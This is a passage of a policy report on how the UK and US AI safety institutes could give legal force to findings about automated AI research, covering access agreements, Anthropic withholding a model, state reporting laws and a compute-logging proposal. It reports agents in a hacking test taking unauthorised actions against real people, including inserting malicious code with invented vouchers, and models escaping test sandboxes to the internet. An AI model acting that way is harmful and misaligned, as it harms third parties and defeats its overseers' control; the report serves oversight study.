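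A week later the government added an AI clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as health, energy and transport. Narayan had said that the changes would cover the identification and review of serious AI incidents, including near misses (Muncaster 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and consultation and secondary legislation will follow.

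Smith, a critic of the clause, reads it far more broadly. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run tests of its own and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith fears that this would slow British access to new models, and cites GovAI research finding that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

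If Smith is right, the clause would give ministers much of the access that AISI lacks, but it probably wouldn't support a finding on research automation. British courts require ministers to use a power for the purposes Parliament had in mind, a rule the House of Lords set in *Padfield* (1968). A minister who used a cyber-security power to find out what share of a company's research AI leads would have to explain how the answer was relevant to the safety of hospitals or power stations. An investigation of escaped agents would be much easier to justify, and its records might also show how closely people had supervised the work. But officials would learn about automation only incidentally, and only at companies that had suffered an incident.

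On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing, according to Business Quarter. This seems to conflict with a clause that might let ministers order tests, but the two are compatible if the government wants to be able to investigate particular suppliers without requiring every frontier developer to submit every new model.

### CAISI and its parent agency

CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does have a statute, which mostly covers measurement, research and technical standards. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added AI to NIST's work, including producing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Neither law lets NIST license, inspect or fine AI developers.

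NIST does have compulsory powers when it investigates major building failures. Congress granted them in the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center. NIST's teams can enter sites, examine records and obtain subpoenas, then publish the cause of the failure and recommend changes to building codes. They can't force any city to adopt the changes. NIST used the Act to study the twin towers and, later, the 2021 collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida. The Act is a useful precedent because it gave a measurement agency the power to demand evidence without making it a regulator.

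CAISI appears to have no statute of its own. The Biden administration set up its predecessor by executive action, which is partly why a new Commerce Secretary could rename it and change its mission. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the institute in law, but Congress didn't pass it. CAISI still depends on agreements with companies for access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish test results.

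Three proposals from members of Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
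| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence before any release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft for discussion) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Safety standards, and blocking of release by the Commerce Secretary |

Only the SAFE draft deals directly with research automation. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to building them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, a stage the EU's rules may not cover.

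These powers would make a finding fully binding. If CAISI required people to approve every large experiment, and its evaluators found AI agents launching them without approval, the company would be breaking the law. CAISI might not need a general definition of "automated", because it could check whether a named person had approved each experiment. Approval is far easier to prove in court than a doubling in the pace of progress.

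The draft's weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. That is a long wait, given how quickly Anthropic handed research work to AI in 2026. The present Congress also ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The SAFE draft does have a Republican backer, Maloy, which the other two currently lack.

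### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) carries the full text, which comes closer than any other American rule to an official procedure for finding that a model has crossed a threshold:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability and fix the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
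2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
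4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. The order doesn't name CAISI, though CAISI has since taken part in the testing. The order also doesn't mention the automation of AI research. A model that could do the work of a whole research department but was poor at hacking would stay outside the class.

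The administration finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its tests as assessments of offensive hacking ability that companies are free to decline. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so the framework could cover research automation, but the order doesn't call for that.

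The order shows that an American agency can set a threshold and judge models against it without a new Act of Congress. But it is a poor model for a public declaration, because the NSA helps to set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do little outside work and don't depend on AI companies' money, should assess the models, and that officials with security clearance should make the final decision. For research automation, CAISI could do the assessment and another body could make the decision.

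### Borrowing another body's powers

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored only on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls let the department require a licence before controlled technology goes abroad or, in many cases, to a foreign national inside the United States. A company with customers and engineers from dozens of countries can't easily keep a product running under such a rule.

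The order's promise about licensing didn't prevent this, because it applied only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserved departments' existing legal powers. Anthropic would also have had few ways to fight the action in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind these controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, though a company can still argue that an action is unconstitutional.

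It isn't clear whether a CAISI finding played any part. The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities" but doesn't identify who assessed them. It may have been CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models and belongs to the same department, but it may also have been the NSA or Anthropic itself. In any case, the legal force came from export law, and the department didn't need a published finding.

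The June action is only partly encouraging for a declaration on research automation. The Commerce Secretary oversees both CAISI and the office that runs export controls, so a CAISI declaration could lead to a restriction within days. But export controls govern who receives a technology, so they wouldn't stop a company's American staff from using an unreleased model to build its successor in an American data centre. A company might even put more chips into automated research if it couldn't sell the model.

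Government purchasing is a slower route, but NIST's standards already gain force through it. Congress lets the Commerce Secretary make some of NIST's computer-security standards compulsory for federal agencies, and the Pentagon writes NIST's requirements for protecting sensitive information into its contracts. NIST has no power over defence contractors, but they must follow those requirements or lose the work. An agency could likewise buy AI services only from developers that agree to keep people in charge of research once CAISI declares that a threshold has been crossed. Developers could refuse and give up the sales, so this would work best on companies that value the government as a customer.

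British ministers could gain something similar through other late amendments to the cyber bill, which would let them restrict risky technology suppliers to critical infrastructure (Townsend 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*). A minister could cite an AISI finding as a reason to exclude a developer, though research automation alone might not make the developer's products dangerous to a power station. Excluding the developer would also take its model away from the hospitals and energy companies that used it.

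In the UK, AISI's findings could also take effect through technical guidance. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, isn't a regulator, but regulators use its Cyber Assessment Framework to judge whether essential services are secure enough. Narayan told MPs in September that the government would consider strengthening protections for autonomous AI through that framework, a forthcoming statutory code or the centre's guidance, with AISI supplying evidence (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). A regulator could therefore end up enforcing a document that includes an AISI measurement. The duties would fall on the organisations the regulator supervises, such as a water company using AI agents, and not necessarily on the laboratory that built the agents.

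Parliament could also give a testing body a narrow power. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate "approved testers" to check whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse images. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, as one possible tester. The law would specify the purpose of the testing and let ministers choose the expert body, which wouldn't have to become a general regulator.

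### The shortest change in each country

In Britain, the quickest way to give a declaration legal effect would be to attach it to the October clause. Parliament could add one more ground for using the clause's powers, roughly as follows:

> If the AI Security Institute declares that a developer has crossed the research automation threshold set in regulations, the Secretary of State may inspect the developer and test its models, including those used only internally.

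AISI would still not be a regulator, and a minister would still decide whether to inspect. The declaration would be binding in a limited sense, since it would expose the developer to an inspection it couldn't lawfully refuse. Putting the threshold in regulations would let ministers update it without a new Act. The words about internal use would avoid the gap in the EU's rules. Since the government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, Parliament would probably need a later bill to make the change. Enforcement would be easier against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than against a company whose data centres and research staff are all in America.

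In the United States, the President could act without Congress. An executive order could require the Commerce Secretary to decide, within 14 days of a CAISI declaration, whether to restrict exports of the developer's models, and to publish the reasons. The order would use powers the department already has, so it would be subject to the same limits. The next President could also revoke it quickly, as Trump did with Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

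A lasting change would need an Act of Congress. The shortest useful one would take the human-oversight power from the SAFE draft, let CAISI use it after declaring that a threshold had been crossed, and give CAISI subpoena powers like those NIST already has for investigating building collapses. Congress would have to define the threshold itself or clearly instruct CAISI to do so. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so if the Act referred to "automated research" without defining it, a court would decide what that meant.

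## What voluntary access shows, and whether bad news ends it

Until Congress or Parliament changes the law, AISI and CAISI will see only what developers show them under voluntary access agreements, which a developer can end at any time. These agreements have produced good evidence of what models can do but, as far as outsiders can tell, very little about how companies do their research, which is what a declaration would be about.

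### What the developers have agreed to

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the two older partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, which are normally not legally binding. CAISI had renegotiated both, but it doesn't appear to have published any of the five agreements.

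AISI also relies on voluntary access. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers are usually less specific. In January Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

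In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the testers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. AISI can also switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the automatic filters that block attempts to use a model for hacking, to see the model's full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), customers can't buy the models in that form.

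That is generous access for measuring hacking ability. A declaration on research automation needs other things:

| Evidence | Why a declaration needs it | What the institutes are known to get |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Companies put models to work on research before releasing them | Part of it: models on their way to release, sometimes at several stages |
| Staff time records | They show how much of the work people still do | Nothing known |
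| Agent logs | They show what AI did and how closely people supervised it | Logs of the institutes' own tests, not of a company's research |
| Compute allocation | It helps to separate the effect of automation from the effect of more chips | Nothing known |
| Rate of progress | Pace thresholds depend on it | The institutes' own test scores over time, but no regular supply of companies' internal measures |

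Companies do pass some of this on. AISI's November letter to the Prime Minister used OpenAI's count of agent hours and Anthropic's figure for the share of research that AI leads. But no published term obliges a company to supply such figures, calculate them in a particular way or let an institute check them.

A company can give outsiders much more access when it chooses to. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests meant to be closed off from it. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. An institute with the same rights over a company's research could find out who had approved which experiments,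 but it would struggle to establish in eight weeks that progress had doubled.

### The model AISI didn't get

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 was for general use. Mythos 5.1, which allows more sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, went only to approved partners, and AISI was not among them. The Financial Times reported this about a week later and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI until after launch. Comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1.

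Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. In its launch post, the company said only that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, but the Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

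Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought the withheld model was only the beginning, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and wanted compulsory testing. The Next Web suggested that a single withheld model might be an exception, and that the next launch would show whether it was.

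A reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Kelly counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but both rounds of stories seem to be about Mythos 5.1.

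On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Rozen (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that Narayan was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption roughly matches the time between Politico's story and the reversal. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 41 days if it began at launch.

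The matter came up in Parliament again on 30 November, when David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked the Foreign Office whether it had talked to Washington about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, answered on 3 December that AISI "maintains strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the most capable models before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). He named no models, so MPs couldn't tell from his answer whether AISI had ever received Mythos 5.1, or had tested Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November.

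### Whether a finding was behind it

On 4 August, four weeks before the launch, AISI embarrassed Anthropic by reporting that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

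In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35 (3%). Anthropic then withheld its next model and OpenAI shared its own, which is what one would expect if bad findings ended access.

One would also expect this if Washington had been the cause and Mythos was the more sensitive product. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had made no such finding about Anthropic, and it didn't get Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic's own simulations also showed an improvement, with severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. A company trying to escape a bad result would normally want AISI to confirm that improvement.

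The American explanation also has gaps. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI was allowed to test it. If the White House applied its policy to every new frontier model, it is odd that AISI had Astra before release, unless American agencies had already finished with it.

Anthropic may have had doubts about AISI's testing rather than its conclusions. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, and nobody monitored the test as it ran. AISI's security team noticed only when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Anthropic had similar failures in tests by another outside organisation, and paused all outside hacking tests of unreleased models during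 August.

By 31 August those tests had resumed, on new terms. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a sealed environment with no internet by default, state in each prompt what is off limits, and run monitoring that can stop a test. AISI had promised broadly similar changes on 4 August, but rebuilding a test environment takes time. Mythos 5.1 came out the day after Anthropic's post. If AISI wasn't ready, Anthropic could have had a good safety reason to leave the institute out, but neither side has said so.

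The White House's request is the best-supported explanation for AISI's loss of access, because an official explained the request, the British government confirmed it, and AISI's access returned after the administration dropped it. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI, though Anthropic's silence leaves that possibility open.

### Other delays, and findings that changed nothing

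Access has often come late for reasons unrelated to findings. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, and already had two of OpenAI's models (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). In August, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the US government's approval for the partners who would get their restricted models, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The August pause is the clearest documented case of a developer sharing less because of incidents in testing. It covered every outside tester and was over within about a month. Anthropic also briefly stopped its own hacking tests.

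Access also survived bad news in other cases. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April AISI reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic still gave AISI access to Mythos 5. OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra within about a month of the August report, and AISI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

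These cases are less reassuring than they look, because the findings were useful to the companies. A developer can fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. A report that a model is dangerously good at hacking supports the developer's decision to restrict it and also advertises the model. If AISI declared that a company had automated its research, the company would have nothing to fix before launch and might face pressure to slow down. The nearest comparison is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Anthropic wouldn't show MPs the full report behind that estimate.

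### When a company would stop sharing

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose a developer gains b = 10 from sharing, in useful test results and goodwill from governments, but would lose c = 50 from an adverse finding, which has probability p. On average, sharing is worth b − p × c and refusing is worth nothing, so the developer shares while b is greater than p × c. With these numbers, it stops sharing once p passes 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2.

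Now suppose refusing brings a penalty of 20, perhaps a fine or the loss of government contracts. The company shares while 10 − 50p is greater than −20, so it stops only when p passes 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6.

The chance of an adverse finding rises as a company approaches the threshold. If the threshold is twice the old pace of progress and the institute's estimates have a standard error of 0.5, a company that knows its pace is 1.4 times the old rate has about a 12% chance of an adverse finding, and it keeps sharing. At 1.6 times the old rate, the chance is 21%, and the company stops sharing unless there is a penalty for doing so. The institute would lose its evidence just before that evidence was needed. Every company it could still examine would be comfortably below the threshold, so its published results would be accurate but far too reassuring about the industry.

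The cost of a finding to the company matters as much as the penalty. In the table below, a binding finding costs the company twice as much as a declaration with no legal effect.

| Invented case | Cost of a finding | Penalty for refusing | Company stops sharing once p passes | Its pace at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration only | 50 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Declaration only | 50 | 20 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
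| Binding finding | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Binding finding | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

A law that made findings binding but kept access voluntary could therefore leave an institute with less evidence than it has now. With the higher cost, the penalty would have to rise from 20 to 50 to keep companies sharing until p reached 0.6. That risk is a practical reason to combine binding findings with a power to compel access, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes.

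The model leaves out several influences on a company's decision. Refusing access already does some harm to a company's reputation, as Anthropic found in September when Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called its decision a "worrying precedent". The harm depends on what rivals do. OpenAI's cooperation over Astra made Anthropic stand out, but if both had refused, each could have pointed to the other's refusal. A company that expects to need AISI's help with its next model may also put up with a bad finding about the current one.

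The company's own government may take the decision away from it, which seems to be most of what happened in September. And a company may not mind a finding at all. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way for the whole industry to pace itself, as soon as possible. If a declaration helped to slow its rivals too, Anthropic could lose little or even benefit.

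A company can also limit access without refusing it. It could share the finished model but not the earlier versions, or give the institute four days with it instead of the three weeks it used to give. Nobody outside would notice. An institute worried about this might soften its wording to keep its access, which would be just as hard to see.

Under the simple model, an institute that was refused outright could infer that the company thought an adverse finding fairly likely. That inference is much weaker after September, because an institute that loses access to a model now has to ask first whether Washington told the company to withhold it.

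### What would settle it

The September case would be easier to explain if we knew when the Office of the National Cyber Director first asked Anthropic to hold models back, and when AISI met Anthropic's new testing conditions. If the request came before 1 September, it probably explains the decision by itself, but if it came later, something else must have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Byrne's committee could ask for both dates. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from Anthropic and AISI, and the companies faced questions about how they work with the institute, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

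To test the general claim, someone would have to keep a register of when the institute asked for access to each frontier model, when it got access, how many days it had before release, which safeguards it could switch off, and what the developer refused and why. AISI could publish the entries a year late, which would answer most of the objection to a running commentary. AISI would also have to rate how critical each of its findings was before it knew how the company would react.

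Researchers could then compare companies over the same period, to avoid mistaking the effect of a White House request to all of them for the effect of a finding. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that AISI publishes a harsh finding about one developer and nothing about another. Over the next year, the first developer cuts AISI's average time with a new model from 20 days to 12, and the second cuts it from 20 to 17. The second developer's three-day cut suggests what would have happened without the finding, so the finding might explain about five days of the first developer's eight-day cut. With only half a dozen frontier developers, each releasing a few major models a year, researchers could need several years of records to distinguish an effect of that size from ordinary variation.

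## Whether mandatory reports could supply the evidence

An institute that loses voluntary access could still learn something from reports that companies must file by law. California and the EU already require such reports, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. All three state laws cover a company's internal use of its models, which the EU's rules largely do not. But the state laws are about disasters that a model might cause, and a company could comply fully without revealing how much of its research is done by AI.

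### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months unless the company tells the office it will follow another "reasonable schedule". Companies must also report critical safety incidents and state whether each one involved internal use.

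The amended text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) repeats much of this wording but is stricter in places. A company can't change its reporting schedule unless the state agrees, and it has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's summary, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

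The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets the deadlines. A company that has signed the code also gives the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, normally by the time it releases the model.

| Law | Who receives the reports | Regular reports | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of internal-use risk, every three months by default | Within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
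| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Summary of internal-use risk, every three months by default | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also go to the Attorney General | Regular summaries of internal-use risk | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
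| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office | Model report at release, with later updates | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 does not mention automated AI research. It requires companies to assess "catastrophic risk", defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. New York uses the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the Illinois version "virtually identical". A company whose agents ran its entire research programme would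 therefore have nothing to report unless it thought this could lead to such an incident. It might well think so, since unsupervised agents are harder to control. Automation would then appear in the summary as a cause of risk, and the company could describe it however it chose.

The incident rules are just as narrow. Most apply only after someone has died or been injured, or after a catastrophic risk has become real. IFP notes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents broke out and attacked other companies. The closest reportable category is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which leaves a company plenty of room to argue that an incident doesn't qualify.

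The EU's code covers the ability to automate AI research, so the AI Office might receive test results on a model's research skills, but not a record of the research the model had done inside the company.

State law reaches research automation indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the framework must cover models that a company uses extensively but hasn't released. If a company wrote a research automation threshold like Anthropic's into its framework, then crossed the threshold without taking the precautions it had promised, it would be breaking the law. A materially false statement about its compliance would also be illegal, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. But no company has to include such a threshold, and one that did could later remove it if it published its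 reasons. Illinois law also allows this.

The laws also provide few ways to catch a company that files inaccurate reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois will add yearly audits from 2028, though these check a company against its own framework. Late changes to California's bill made internal-use assessments confidential instead of public and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

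### Whether the institutes may see the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict companies' internal-use summaries to people with a "specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 lets the office or the Attorney General forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, which includes CAISI. The clause doesn't list the internal-use summaries, and lawyers would normally take that omission to mean that the office can't forward them. CAISI could therefore read about an accident, but probably not about a lab's ordinary operations.

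New York's law allows more sharing, since its office may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". CAISI clearly qualifies. AISI might too, because the Act doesn't define the phrase, but a state office would probably hesitate to send an American company's secrets to a foreign government without clearer authority. Anything the office forwards is exempt from disclosure under New York's freedom of information law. Once a federal agency held a summary, federal disclosure law would apply, but that law has its own exemption for confidential business information.

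Article 78 of the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information abroad only with the "regulatory authorities" of countries that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it. AISI's founders promised that it wouldn't be a regulator, and CAISI isn't one either. The institutes' non-regulatory role makes companies comfortable with them, but it could also prevent the EU from sharing its files with them.

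A whistleblower could get round some of this. SB 53 protects certain employees who take a concern to a federal authority, which includes CAISI but not AISI. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and who have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the Act or creating a specific and substantial danger. An ordinary research engineer who noticed that nobody was approving experiments any more would usually not be protected.

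Even if an institute got the summaries, it couldn't publish much from them. California's annual report on incidents, due by 1 January 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated. New York's first report, due a year later, may also include anything its office considers relevant to frontier model safety. That could include research automation, but the office can only write about what companies have sent it.

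### What a certifier would want

Someone checking whether a company had crossed a research automation threshold would want it to report at least the share of its research that AI leads, the computing power it gives to AI agents, the time between its model generations, and its researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them. None of the state laws requires any of these. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the operations and time used to train each model, but this describes the finished model rather than the research behind it.

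Release dates are already public, and SB 53 requires companies to state them. But if the gap between releases shrinks from eight months to five, the company might be doing its research faster, or it might just be releasing finished models sooner. A certifier would need to know when the company started using each model internally.

IFP's longer list includes how often people review AI's work on each type of task, how computing power is split between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It also wants progress broken down by cause, such as better algorithms, better data or more chips. However, IFP wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily and recommends against requiring it by law. It accepts that the most sensitive information may be suitable only for the government.

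### Logging the work of every chip

Computing power is the easiest of the four to record, because a company's systems already have to assign jobs to chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal published on 17 November, describes how a company could turn those records into a regular disclosure.

The company would log every job on every chip it uses. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the job's owner, the code and data involved, and any AI agent that started the job. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, mainly work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't. AI would do part of the sorting and people the rest. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, its methods, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects drawn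 at random from those it had classified as not making models more capable. An outside auditor would check the results.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Another 7% is idle, and the rest goes to smaller items such as safety research and misuse filters.

The scheme is designed to help slow AI development by moving chips away from capabilities research, so the published totals don't break down the research by who did it. Two companies could both report 64% even if people launched every experiment at one and AI agents launched nearly all of them at the other. The underlying log would show the difference, because it records the agent that started each job. An institute would learn more about research automation from one extra line calculated from that log than from the whole published disclosure. That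 line still wouldn't show who thought of the experiments, since an AI agent may launch 500 that a person came up with.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand a company that wanted to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. However, the scheme exists only on paper, and they wrote in the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

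Whether a 6% error is small depends on the question. Suppose the error is a share of all the company's computing power, and the company has 500,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Then 30,000 chips could be doing something other than what the disclosure claims. Those chips would take about 39 days to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the level at which SB 53 starts to apply, so the company could hide two training runs of that size in a quarter. But a 6% error would hardly matter for working out whether AI agents launched 30% or 70% of experiments.

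The scheme has other weak points:

- The line between capabilities research and other research is blurred. Dean and Larsen admit that there are many edge cases, and a project that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more useful.
- A company could do research on chips outside the log, for example by renting them or by using another company's models. Dean and Larsen worry most about this and about misclassified research, because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying.
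- Some customers use a service under which the company keeps no record of their data. The log would then contain no transcript, so an auditor would have to infer what the work was.
- Executives could deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives.

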